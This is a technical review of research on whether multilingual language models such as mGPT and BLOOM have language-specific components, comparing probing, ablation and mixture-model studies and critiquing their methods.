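# Language specialisation inside multilingual language models: evidence from GPT-2, mGPT, BLOOM and later models

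## The three models and what counts as a language-specific part

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text comes next, and a multilingual language model is one trained on text in many languages. BLOOM, for example, uses a single set of numerical weights to continue sentences in French, Hindi or Yoruba. Nobody assigned particular weights to particular languages, because training adjusted all of them to predict the text better. Finding out whether BLOOM has parts specific to French, or handles French with the same parts it uses for other languages, therefore requires examining the inside of the model.

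Basirat (2025), in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, borrows three types of learner from the study of human bilingualism. A "coordinate" learner keeps a separate system for each language. A "sub-coordinate" learner handles the weaker language by internally translating it into the stronger one, which for most language models would be English. A "compound" learner has one core of concepts and grammar, which each language puts into words differently. A model could also mix these, with shared processing in some layers and separate processing in others. Whether a model has language-specific parts also depends on what counts as a part. For example, French and Spanish text could occupy different regions of a model's internal space even though the same units process both.

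### From tokens to predictions

GPT-2, mGPT and BLOOM are all decoder-only transformers, the design behind most language models since. The model works on tokens, which Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, define as units of text such as a word, part of a word, a character or a byte. It treats the probability of a text as a product of next-token predictions:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

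Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights to raise these probabilities on real text.

A tokeniser splits text into tokens before the model processes it. All three models use byte-level byte pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from sample text. It starts with the 256 possible bytes, merges a pair of neighbours that often occur together into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Languages that make up much of the sample end up with whole words as tokens, while words in rare languages are split into fragments, sometimes smaller than a letter. The input to the model's first layer is therefore already unequal across languages.

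The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token, and each layer revises this list in turn. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, it has 2,048 entries and passes through 24 layers. (A parameter is one adjustable weight.) Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward part. The attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. In a decoder-only model, they cannot use information from later tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the hidden state and passes it through a fixed curve to produce a single number, its activation. The activation scales a fixed list of numbers, which the layer adds to the hidden state. By convention, a layer has four times as many neurons as the hidden state has entries, so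 BLOOM 1.7B has close to 200,000 neurons across its 24 layers.

Each head and neuron adds to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, so researchers can switch one off, let the rest of the model run, and see what changes. This procedure is called ablation. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary against the final hidden state and converts the scores into probabilities.

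The likely next tokens after a French half-sentence are French, so the final hidden state must carry some information about the language for the model to predict them well. It remains unclear whether the middle layers also carry this information, and whether any dedicated component puts it there.

### GPT-2, mGPT and BLOOM

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes four sizes of the model. They were trained on WebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit with at least three "karma", a rough count of approving votes. After cleaning, WebText contained a little over 8 million documents and took up 40 GB.

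This literature treats GPT-2 as the English-only model, which is nearly right. Radford and colleagues removed non-English pages from its training data, but a language detector still found about 10 MB of French, or 0.025% of the corpus. Some of it was in English articles that quote a French phrase and then translate it, which a page filter could not catch. GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU (a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations) when translating French into English, far below the 33.5 of the best system trained without paired translations. From English into French it scored only 5, slightly worse than swapping words one by one with a bilingual word list. These results are poor, but better than a model trained on no French should manage.

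Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, looked for this kind of leakage in six supposedly English corpora, including OpenWebText, an open copy of WebText. They used a classifier to flag non-English lines, then read 200 of the flagged lines from OpenWebText. They found that 175 were entirely in another language and 12 were actually English. They estimate that each corpus contains between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. They did not test GPT-2, but RoBERTa, an English model of the same period, predicted text better in languages that had leaked more into its training data. They conclude that no model trained at scale is truly monolingual. In all of these studies, an "unseen" language is therefore one the developers did not deliberately include, though some of it probably got into the training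 data.

mGPT is a multilingual counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues (2022), in *mGPT*, trained versions with 1.3 and 13 billion parameters on 61 languages from 25 language families, and went out of their way to include languages that other models neglect, such as Tuvan, Yakut and Kalmyk. Chinese is missing from their list; the one Sino-Tibetan language on it is Burmese.

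Descriptions of mGPT's training data disagree, partly because two models share the name. This report covers the one published by ai-forever. THUMT's *mGPT*, from 2021, is an unrelated model that covers 101 languages and has a vocabulary of 250,100 tokens. An older version of ai-forever's description of its model on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, lists 60 languages instead of 61. The paper by Shliazhko and colleagues is more reliable. It gives 46 billion characters from Wikipedia and 442 billion from C4, a cleaned web crawl, for 600 GB in all. C4 here must mean the multilingual edition, mC4, rather than the better-known English one, because Shliazhko and colleagues write that they drew languages from "the tail of the C4 language list". The download page for ai-forever's *mGPT* also has the tag "mc4".

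The mGPT paper charts the tokens per language on a logarithmic scale and gives no percentage for English, so it is hard to tell how much of that text was English. Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024), in *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, could not find exact amounts for Basque, Hindi and Swahili either. The length of training is also a little uncertain. The mGPT paper gives 400 billion tokens, but its batch size, window length and number of steps multiply out to about 630 billion.

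BLOOM is much better documented. It came out of BigScience, an open collaboration with over 1,200 registered participants and a grant of time on a French public supercomputer. Le Scao and colleagues trained six sizes, from 559 million to 176 billion parameters, on a corpus called ROOTS: 1.61 terabytes in 46 natural languages (simplified and traditional Chinese count as two) and 13 programming languages. They list the size of every language in bytes. English has 485 GB, which is 30% of the corpus, the same share that *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (2023) reports, or 34% if one leaves out the program code. Simplified Chinese follows with 16%, French with 13%, and Spanish and code with about 11% each. At the other end is Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa, with 170 kilobytes, nearly three million times less than English. German, Japanese,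 Korean and Russian are not on the list at all. (Byte counts flatter some scripts. A Hindi or Chinese character usually takes three bytes where an unaccented Latin letter takes one.)

BLOOM's developers gave its tokeniser an unusually large vocabulary so that sharing it between languages would not make tokenisation much worse for any major language. The tokeniser produces 1.15 tokens per word on English, the same as GPT-2's. On Arabic it produces 1.34, compared with 1.16 for a tokeniser built for Arabic alone.

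| | GPT-2 | mGPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117M, 345M, 762M, 1.54B | 1.3B, 13B | 559M, 1.1B, 1.7B, 3B, 7.1B, 176B |
| Layers | 12, 24, 36, 48 | 24, 40 | 24, 24, 24, 30, 30, 70 |
| Numbers in a hidden state | 768 to 1,600 | 2,048 and 5,120 | 1,024 to 14,336 |
| Training text | WebText, 40 GB | Wikipedia and mC4, 600 GB | ROOTS, 1.61 TB |
| Natural languages | English, with leakage | 61 | 46 |
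| Share of English | nearly all | not stated | 30% |
| Tokens seen in training | not stated | 400B | 341B (366B for the largest) |
| Vocabulary | 50,257 | 100,000 in the tokeniser trials | 250,680 |
| Training window, in tokens | 1,024 | 512 | 2,048 |

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who write that a model has "language-specific" parts can mean at least four things, and the evidence each one needs is different.

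The weakest claim is that a language is decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can name the language of a text from the model's hidden states alone. Classifiers trained on text in several languages nearly always can. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports accuracy above 90% at every layer after the initial lookup, in six models and five languages, with most of the gain in the first layer. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) takes a stricter approach, using 400,000 sentences, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, so that the meaning stays fixed while the language changes. The sentences form three clusters by language, sharply at layer 16 and still clearly at layer 8, in a part of the model that earlier work had thought more language-neutral. The paper takes this as initial evidence that the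 model uses the information, but the clusters show only that the information is present, and later layers may ignore it.

A component is language-selective if it is more active on one language than on others. Researchers test this by running text in several languages through the model and comparing, for example, a neuron's average activation on each. Unlike decodability, selectivity points to a particular place in the model, but the evidence is still only correlational because researchers observe the neuron without changing it. They also have to choose how much more active a neuron must be to count as selective, and this threshold differs between methods.

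To test the two stronger claims, the researcher has to intervene on the model. Let D(French) be the rise in the model's average loss on French text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, when the researcher ablates a component. The component is necessary for French if D(French) is clearly above zero and above the rise from ablating a random component of the same kind. It is separable if it is necessary for French and D is close to zero for every other language. Only a separable component fits the everyday idea of a "French part" of the model, which one could remove while leaving its English intact.

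In an invented example, a neuron in layer 10 of a model reacts to common French words such as *les*, *des* and *est*, so its activation averages 2.0 on French text and 0.1 on other text. The neuron is clearly language-selective. French is also decodable from it, because labelling a sentence French when the neuron's average activation over that sentence exceeds 1 is nearly always correct. But setting its activation to zero throughout only raises the loss on French from 2.500 to 2.501 and leaves the loss on English at 2.300. The neuron is not necessary for French, so it cannot be separable either.

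Removing this neuron may do no harm because later layers give almost no weight to what it adds to the hidden state, or because forty other neurons react to the same words and make up for its absence. In the second case, ablating all forty-one together might severely damage the model's French, even though no single neuron is necessary. This is why ablation studies usually remove neurons in batches, and why one harmless removal proves little.

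Suppose instead that ablation raises the French loss to 3.1. The neuron is now necessary for French. If the Spanish and Italian losses rise by nearly as much, though, it is not separable, and it more likely does some job the Romance languages share, even though it is selective for French. Conversely, a neuron that is equally active in every language, and so not selective, may be necessary for French simply because it is necessary for every language.

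### Why the three models are not a controlled experiment

GPT-2 is an English-only model and the other two are multilingual, but differences between the three can't be attributed to language alone, because their training data and architectures also differ. GPT-2 learned from 40 GB of text and BLOOM from forty times as much, about a tenth of it program code. mGPT alternates ordinary attention layers with "sparse" ones, in which each token can draw on only some of the earlier tokens. BLOOM handles word order by weakening attention to distant tokens (a scheme called ALiBi), whereas GPT-2 adds position information to each token at the start. BLOOM also has an extra normalisation step right after the embedding lookup. Any of these differences could affect where language information ends up in a model.

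The two most closely matched models are mGPT 1.3B and BLOOM 1.7B. Both have 24 layers of the same size and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. (Basirat's table gives 1,536 for this BLOOM, which is the width of the 1.1B version.) BLOOM has about 305 million more parameters, almost all of them from its larger vocabulary, since each extra token needs its own list of 2,048 numbers.

Only 17 languages appear on both mGPT's and BLOOM's training lists, among them English, French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Of the 21 languages in Basirat's test set, mGPT trained on 17 and BLOOM on 8, with 7 in common, so an average over "seen languages" covers different languages for each model. The unseen groups differ even more. BLOOM's includes German, Russian and Japanese, while mGPT's includes Chinese and Czech. BLOOM's unseen group is also uncertain, because 38% of its training corpus, ROOTS, came from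 a web crawl that may have included text in German and other unlisted languages.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, treat the model family as a confound because architecture and training data change together from one family to the next, so a pattern across families could come from either. They therefore check whether a pattern also holds among the sizes of a single family. Kryvosheieva and Levy do much the same in their study of grammar, since the versions of BLOOM share an architecture and a corpus, as do the two versions of mGPT. But versions within a family don't always share training data. The 4.5-billion-parameter version of XGLM, a multilingual family from Meta, was trained on 134 languages, while the other versions were trained on 30, and it did worse at Basque grammar than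 most of the smaller and larger ones. Kryvosheieva and Levy suggest two causes, too little text in the rarer languages and too many languages for a model of that size, but they could not tell which was right because both had changed at once. Comparisons between GPT-2, mGPT and BLOOM have the same problem with more variables, and two sizes of mGPT are too few to show much about how a pattern changes with size.

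All three models are also old, and all but the largest version of BLOOM are small. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its 2025 model family, Qwen3, on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, roughly a hundred times as many tokens as BLOOM. The largest BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, is big even now, but studies of BLOOM's internals mostly use versions with up to 7.1 billion, which fit on ordinary research hardware.

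Researchers keep using these models because anyone can download the weights, which the methods in this report require. Holmström and colleagues include BLOOM "despite" its age because other researchers had already validated one of the measures being tested on it. BLOOM also has some public checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Its developers published the number of bytes of training text in each language. Qwen3's developers have not disclosed their proportions, so nobody outside Alibaba can check whether a language with few dedicated neurons in Qwen3 also had little training text.

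## How far apart mGPT and BLOOM hold their languages

Two studies from the University of Copenhagen measured hidden states in the same two models, mGPT 1.3B and BLOOM 1.7B, and reached seemingly opposite results. Basirat found that languages become easier to tell apart with every layer. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found that languages start apart, converge in the middle layers and separate again towards the output.

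Both studies used the Parallel Universal Dependencies treebanks, which contain the same 1,000 news and Wikipedia sentences in 21 languages, with a part-of-speech label on every word. The sentences are translations of one another, so a difference between the French and Hindi hidden states cannot come from a difference in topic.

### Separation that rises with depth

Basirat ran all 1,000 sentences in each language through mGPT and BLOOM and, for comparison, through mBERT and two sizes of XLM-R. The comparison models are encoder-only: they read a sentence in both directions at once and learn by filling in blanks. At each layer, Basirat trained a small classifier to name the language of a token from its hidden state. The score is the usable information, the amount by which the hidden state X reduces the classifier's uncertainty about the language Y:

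I(Y; X) = H(Y | ∅) − H(Y | X)

H(Y | X) is the classifier's average loss on tokens it did not train on. H(Y | ∅) is the loss of a classifier whose input is always zero, so that it can only guess from how common each language is. Dividing by this second quantity puts every task on the same scale:

normalised usable information = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y | ∅)

With eight equally common languages, guessing gives a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. If using the hidden states lowers the loss to 0.52, the normalised score is 0.75. "Usable" information here means only what this classifier, a two-layer network trained on a single pass through its data, can extract. Basirat first compressed the hidden states with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and kept enough of those directions to preserve 95% of the variation.

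In mGPT and BLOOM, usable information about the language increases through all 24 layers. Plots of BLOOM's hidden states show the languages overlapping heavily in the lower layers and occupying almost entirely separate regions near the top, even for unseen languages such as German, Finnish and Swedish. In the encoder-only models, scores for usable information instead peak at about the second layer, fall through the middle and recover at the end.

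Unseen languages follow the same upward trend in both decoders but score well below the seen ones. Basirat attributes the gap to training coverage. The tokenisers may also contribute, because they cut words from unseen languages into short fragments, and a two-letter fragment could come from almost any language.

Basirat also measured what the model uses for its predictions. For each of the d entries in a hidden state, the entry's contribution to the next token is

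c = max(0, h × ∂f/∂h)

where h is the value of the entry, f is the score the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and ∂f/∂h is how fast that score changes with the entry. An entry "differentiates" a language if its contributions there differ from its contributions in every other seen language, each time by a t-test at the 1% level. The language differentiation rate of a layer is the share of its entries that pass.

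In mGPT the rate rises with depth. In BLOOM it stays at roughly 40–50% for unseen languages and gradually falls for seen ones. Seen languages score higher in both models. Basirat interprets the decline as a sign that BLOOM shares some features between languages in its upper layers. Usable information still rises in those layers, so a smaller share of entries must be carrying a clearer signal.

These rates are weaker evidence of separation between languages than they seem. With around 20,000 words per language, a t-test at the 1% level detects a difference of about 0.026 standard deviations, which can be real and still have no practical effect. The contributions would differ even if the middle of the model treated all languages alike, because f is the score of a French token in a French sentence and of a Hindi token in a Hindi one. The two models' rates also can't be compared directly, because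 an entry has to pass 16 comparisons to differentiate a seen language in mGPT but only seven in BLOOM.

### Shared grammar and the pull of English

A "compound" learner would have one notion of a noun or a verb for all its languages. Basirat tested for this by training classifiers to predict each token's part of speech. Usable information for this task is low at the bottom of every model, peaks around the middle and falls towards the top. Basirat then predicted the language and the part of speech together. In the decoders, the joint score rises with depth, and in BLOOM's upper layers the nouns and verbs form small clusters inside each language's region. The joint version of the differentiation rate is again higher for seen languages. Basirat concludes that the decoders represent universal grammar inside language-specific spaces, which makes compound learning less likely.

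The joint score cannot support that conclusion. Anyone with one classifier for language and another for part of speech can multiply their probabilities and get a joint prediction, so

H(language, part of speech | X) ≤ H(language | X) + H(part of speech | X)

for classifiers flexible enough to do the multiplying. Whenever both properties are easy to read off, the joint score is high as well, whether the model has one representation of nouns or 21. A better test would train the part-of-speech classifier on French alone and apply it to Hindi. If it still worked, the two languages would be marking nouns in the same way.

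Basirat's last test is for "sub-coordinate" learning, in which the model would handle other languages through English. *Don't Trust ChatGPT when Your Question is not in English* (2023) had earlier tried to sort language models into these types of bilingual using ChatGPT's answers and, according to Basirat, found signs of sub-coordinate learning. Basirat instead compared the models' hidden states using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. If a model turned French into something English-like, the divergence between its French and English hidden states should shrink in the middle layers, but in both decoders it peaks there. At the top, BLOOM moves further from English while mGPT moves sharply towards it. Basirat discounts mGPT's shift because translation into English should happen earlier.

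The divergence reaches several thousand in the decoders and only about 80 in the encoders, but its size is less informative than it seems because a constant offset between two languages' hidden states increases it. A model could add such an offset to French without changing anything else about how it represents French words.

### One Gaussian per language

Shani and Basirat used a smaller sample, the first 100 sentences in each of nine languages. Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish are in both models' training data, and Czech and Icelandic are in neither. They averaged the hidden states of each word's tokens and applied PCA with a cut-off of 98%. Then, at each layer, they fitted one Gaussian per language, a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and spread in every direction. They combined the nine Gaussians into a mixture that gives every language the same prior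 weight.

For any word with hidden state h, the mixture gives a probability that h belongs to language T's cloud:

P(T | h) = N(h; μ_T, Σ_T) / Σ_L N(h; μ_L, Σ_L)

N is the density at h of a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ_T, and the sum in the denominator runs over all nine languages. The dominance score of T is the average of P(T | h) over the words of the other eight languages. Shani and Basirat reasoned that if a model translated everything into English internally, words from other languages should fall in the English cloud and give English an unusually high score.

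They also assigned each word to its most probable cloud and used normalised mutual information to measure how well these assignments matched the words' true languages. The score is 0 if the assignment gives no information about the true language and 1 if it fully determines it. In both models, the score starts fairly high, drops sharply, and recovers in the upper layers. It is low from layers 3 to 14 in mGPT and 5 to 18 in BLOOM, for both seen and unseen languages.

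Dominance scores are close to zero outside that stretch and close to 0.1 within it. English scores 0.10 at each of these layers in both models. Hindi has the highest scores, up to 0.20 in mGPT and 0.14 in BLOOM. Shani and Basirat interpret a score of 0.1 as modest, with each language dominating about a tenth of the words from the others. They conclude that the middle layers form a shared space that no single language dominates.

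With nine clouds, a mixture that could not tell the languages apart would give each one a probability of 1/9, or 0.11. The sum of the nine published scores at each layer implies that a word's own language receives an average probability of about 0.16 in mGPT's middle layers and 0.20 in BLOOM's. These values are close to 0.11, so by this measure the languages have almost merged.

That makes the case against a dominant language weaker, too. If a model did turn every sentence into English-like vectors, all nine clouds would sit on top of one another, English included, and the scores would come out even. Even scores are therefore what one would expect both from a neutral shared space and from complete translation into English. (The claim that models work through English rests mainly on a different method, the logit lens, which converts middle-layer hidden states into words.)

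The confusion matrices, which show where the mixture puts each language's words, are also puzzling. The table gives the percentages for three of the nine possible destinations.

| True language | mGPT: own | mGPT: Hindi | mGPT: English | BLOOM: own | BLOOM: Hindi | BLOOM: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 56.2 | 18.6 | 3.4 | 41.8 | 35.2 | 2.5 |
| Czech | 48.2 | 35.2 | 2.1 | 50.6 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
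| English | 52.1 | 14.6 | – | 43.7 | 26.8 | – |
| French | 63.5 | 17.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 28.2 | 2.4 |
| Hindi | 93.2 | – | 0.7 | 80.2 | – | 1.8 |
| Icelandic | 57.9 | 33.1 | 2.1 | 84.0 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Indonesian | 49.6 | 21.6 | 3.8 | 42.1 | 34.7 | 2.6 |
| Portuguese | 51.4 | 21.0 | 3.8 | 41.7 | 34.0 | 2.3 |
| Spanish | 43.2 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 41.0 | 32.3 | 2.4 |

Shani and Basirat describe these matrices as covering only the middle layers. But the matrices show an average of 57% of words in the right cloud for mGPT and 55% for BLOOM, which is hard to reconcile with own-language probabilities of 0.16 and 0.20 in those layers. Over all 24 layers, the same probabilities average about 0.55 and 0.53, so the matrices may well cover the whole of each model. If so, errors are about twice as common in the middle layers as the table suggests, because they hardly occur in the outer layers.

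Whichever layers the measurements cover, English attracts almost no words from other languages, although it is by far the largest language in BLOOM's training data. Hindi attracts between 15% and 35% of the words from every other language in mGPT, and more than a quarter of the words from each of the other seen languages in BLOOM. Shani and Basirat understate this by calling it a slightly higher rate, and say they know of no linguistic or computational reason for it. They suggest that Hindi's script and punctuation have unusual statistics, or that the tokenisers cut Hindi into longer sequences.

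The second suggestion might work through the averaging step. An average over many word pieces varies less than an average over two, so a language with heavily fragmented words would get a narrow, tall cloud. Where all nine clouds share a centre, the narrowest is the tallest there, so the typical words of every language are assigned to it. Icelandic in BLOOM fits this pattern. BLOOM was never trained on Icelandic, yet 84% of Icelandic words are assigned to the Icelandic cloud, as are 37% of Czech words. Repeating the analysis with the same spread for all nine languages would show whether the pull disappears.

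Shani and Basirat also looked at which words the mixture assigns to another language's cloud. When the odds favour that cloud by at least ten to one, the words are mostly punctuation marks and proper names. Between English and French, the nouns among them tend to be cognates such as *decade* or loans such as *club*. More ordinary nouns and verbs appear at lower thresholds. A comma looks the same in both languages, so finding it in the wrong cloud is weak evidence about translation.

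### How both results can hold

The two studies agree that the languages move apart in the upper half of each model. They disagree about the first few layers and about whether the middle layers count as separate or shared.

The difference in the first layers probably comes from how the classifiers were fitted and scored. Basirat tested each classifier on tokens it had not trained on. Shani and Basirat describe no such split, so they seem to have scored the same words they used to fit the Gaussians. A hundred English sentences contain about 2,100 words, but fitting a Gaussian over 300 directions requires estimating more than 45,000 variances and covariances. With so few words, the Gaussians can fit their own data closely enough to make almost any set of languages look separate.

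For the middle layers, a toy model helps. Let each hidden state have three numbers, two for meaning and one for language:

| Word | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| English *dog* | (10, 0, 1) |
| French *chien* | (10, 0, −1) |
| English *house* | (0, 10, 1) |
| French *maison* | (0, 10, −1) |

The sign of the third number always matches the language, so the language is perfectly decodable and a good classifier would score a normalised usable information of 1. Without the third number, *dog* and *chien* are identical, so meaning is perfectly shared. *Dog* is 2 units from *chien* and 14.1 from *house*, so nearest neighbours would be grouped by meaning.

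If a later layer stretches the third number to 10 and −10, *dog* is 20 units from *chien* and still 14.1 from *house*, so the words group by language. Decodability and the meaning part have not changed. If the language offset is large at the input, small in the middle and large again near the output, measures of overlap dip in the middle while a classifier's accuracy stays high throughout.

Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found this combination in a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They identified the language of sentences from the FLORES-200 collection with a linear classifier and, separately, from the labels of each sentence's nearest neighbours. They also measured the cosine similarity between translations, averaged over seven datasets. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

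| Qwen2.5-0.5B | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, F1 score | 94.2 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| Nearest neighbours, F1 score | 83.7 | 55.3 | 71.7 |
| Similarity of translations | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.38 |

The linear classifier's score barely changes at the middle layer, while the nearest-neighbour score falls by 28 points. *Language Discrimination Improves Linguistic Learning in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in a speech model, where a linear classifier confuses English and French less than 1% of the time even though the model's representations hardly group by language.

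The toy model also shows how PCA could produce a dip by itself. With offsets of 1 and −1, language accounts for 1 part in 51 of the total variation, or just under 2%. A cut-off of 98% therefore discards the third number, so the English and French clouds coincide exactly and each word is equally likely to belong to either. Something similar could happen in mGPT and BLOOM if a few entries with very large values made up nearly all the variation in their middle layers. The sudden changes in Arabic's dominance score in BLOOM suggest this explanation. The score rises from 0.00 at layer 4 to 0.10 at layer 5, and falls from 0.10 at layer 18 to 0.00 at layer 19. It's hard to see why a gradual merging of languages would start and stop within single layers. The number of directions left at each layer would settle the question, but Shani and Basirat do not report it. Basirat's cut-off of 95% is even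 harsher and may also have lowered the scores in the lower and middle layers of that study.

The two studies' results still conflict. If both studies' clouds were Gaussian, the divergence between two languages would equal the average log-odds that a word belongs to its own language's cloud rather than the other's. A divergence in the thousands would leave almost no word in doubt, yet in the middle layers Shani and Basirat's mixture leaves nearly all of them uncertain. A few extreme tokens could inflate the average, but Basirat does not explain how the study estimated the divergence. Running both analyses on one set of hidden states would take little compute, but nobody seems to have done it.

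### Does separation mean independent processing?

Basirat interprets the separation of languages as coordinate learning, in which a speaker has "separate cognitive systems" for each language. The toy model is a counterexample to this inference. A neuron that takes only the first number of the hidden state would output 10 for both *dog* and *chien*. In a layer made up of such neurons, every step of the processing would be the same for English and French, even though every word's language would remain perfectly decodable.

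Intervening on the hidden states would distinguish the two accounts. If languages differ mainly by an offset, then subtracting the English average from a hidden state and adding the French one should change the output's language but not its content. If each language had its own mechanisms, the altered hidden state would more likely produce nonsense.

Existing results favour the offset, though they come from other models. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) found that languages occupy similar subspaces once one subtracts each language's average, and that shifting a hidden state from one language's average to another's made the model predict words in the new language. Lopo and colleagues applied a refined version of this shift to the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B during generation. They subtracted a vector for the source language, added one for the target, and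 reported that the output changed language with little loss of meaning.

*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) ran the opposite test, erasing the offset in models that match captions to pictures. It used LEACE, a method that removes every linear trace of a property. A classifier's accuracy at naming a caption's language fell from 99.8% to 3–5%, below the chance level of 7.7%. The models' accuracy at finding the right picture changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, no more than after deleting 12 random directions. The language signal therefore made almost no difference to this task, but the same may not hold for text generators, whose output has to be in a particular language.

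Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, work out a general version of the same construction. They represent a concept c in language ℓ by joining a concept vector z of length 1 to a language offset u of length r:

x(c, ℓ) = (z_c ⊕ u_ℓ) / √(1 + r²)

The symbol ⊕ means writing one list of numbers after the other. For two concepts c and d in the same language, the cosine similarity is then

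cos(x_c, x_d) = (cos(z_c, z_d) + r²) / (1 + r²)

The formula doesn't depend on the language, so each language ranks its concepts by similarity in the same order. Bafna and colleagues prove that a concept also stays nearer to its translations than to any other concept, as long as the offsets are neither too close together nor too far apart. The number of extra dimensions required grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. They show that 30 are enough for 7,000 languages, while mGPT 1.3B has 2,048 dimensions in total. Keeping every language decodable while sharing all concepts therefore need not exhaust a model's space.

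Bafna and colleagues trained small four-layer encoders on up to 100 languages and compared the directions that separate languages with those that separate concepts. The two sets are at right angles in the ideal construction, but they overlapped heavily in the trained encoders. In the one setting examined for this, language differences took up as much as half of the available dimensions. Shifting a hidden state along a language direction in such a model would also change its meaning. The encoders are tiny, but the result is a reason not to treat the toy model as a description of BLOOM.

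### Language after a single layer

Basirat's curves rise gradually, whereas *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* reports that nearly all of the gain occurs in the first layer. The published version, *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2026), reports a first-layer gain of 73.5 to 80.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Both versions cover the same six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

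Much of the difference comes from which tokens were classified in each study. Basirat used every token, including commas, names and words like *a* that exist in many languages. The language of these tokens can be identified only after attention has copied in enough of the context. Kim and Lee used the hidden state of the last token in each sentence, which contains no information about the rest of the sentence before the first layer. Accuracy there is at chance, and the scores for the five languages in one model, OpenMath2-8B, are exactly 20%, 0%, 0%, 40% and 40%. These scores would result if each run of the classifier had given a single answer to every sentence, presumably because all the sentences ended in the same token. One round of attention then brings in the earlier words, which make the language obvious. A model that copied a little context forward would show the same separation, though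 the earlier version calls it "an architecture-inherent mechanism".

The earlier version's own figures also do not support its claim of over 90% accuracy at every later layer. GPT-OSS-20B averages 85.5% over the five languages. On Chinese, it averages 71.6% and ends at 59.2% in the last layer.

Kim and Lee also compare each language's direction, as the classifier learned it, with the output vectors of the vocabulary's tokens. Of the tokens closest to the Chinese direction, 16.4% were Chinese in models with a large share of Chinese training text and 3.9% in English-centric ones. The earlier version presents this as evidence that the training mix shapes the model's geometry. But a developer who trains on more Chinese usually also puts more Chinese tokens in the vocabulary, which would give even a random direction more Chinese neighbours, so the comparison needs a random-direction baseline.

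*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* extends the probing to about 200 languages in Llama 3.2 1B, this time averaging the hidden states of whole sentences. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, is 0.91 at the first layer and never drops below 0.88. Differences in writing system account for some of this high score. Thai, the only test language written in its script, scores 0.99 or 1.00, while Hindi, which shares its script with several others, scores about 0.76. Spanish and Portuguese share an alphabet and most of their vocabulary, yet both score at least 0.93 at every layer.

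In the same work, a language's average position evidently depends on the kind of text as well as the language, at least near the output, which complicates the idea of a fixed offset. The language averages come from European Parliament speeches, while the Portuguese test sentences come from the news. At layer 8, all the test sentences lie closest to the Portuguese average, but at layer 16, the last layer, 97% lie closest to the French average.

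### Are the language directions independent of one another?

If each language has its own offset but the offsets are not independent, pushing a model towards Spanish might also push it towards Portuguese. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, examined all 28 pairs among eight Germanic and Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each pair of languages, they collected words and translations that are each a single token, and averaged the differences between their output vectors (the vectors against which the model scores its final hidden state). The average for English and French, for example, gives an English-to-French direction.

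To compare two directions γ and γ′ they used a modified inner product,

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′

where Σ is the covariance of all the output vectors in the vocabulary. Dividing by it corrects for directions in which all tokens vary a lot. A result near zero means that the directions are at right angles, and Marinov and colleagues then call the two contrasts "causally separable". That is a weaker property than separability under ablation.

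Most pairs of directions without a language in common had close to zero overlap. The exceptions tended to involve related languages. German directions also overlapped with a direction for capital letters, which makes sense because German capitalises its nouns. Marinov and colleagues conclude that languages are largely separable but not independent.

Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles, as the paper acknowledges, so the exceptions are more interesting. The paper also finds that the four languages of a family form the corners of a tetrahedron, but this is less informative because any four points do unless they lie in one plane.

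## Finding neurons that respond to one language

The measurements above use the hidden state of a whole layer, so they don't show which neurons in the layer depend on the language. In *Unveiling Multilinguality in Transformer Models*, Bhattacharya and Bojar (2023) recorded the activation of each neuron in XGLM 1.7B as they gave it Czech sentences and their English translations, adding one token at a time. More neurons distinguished the two languages near the input and output than in the middle. The number of neurons that were highly active only on Czech fell in layers 8 to 15. There was no such fall for English, and XGLM was trained on about 93 times as much English text as Czech.

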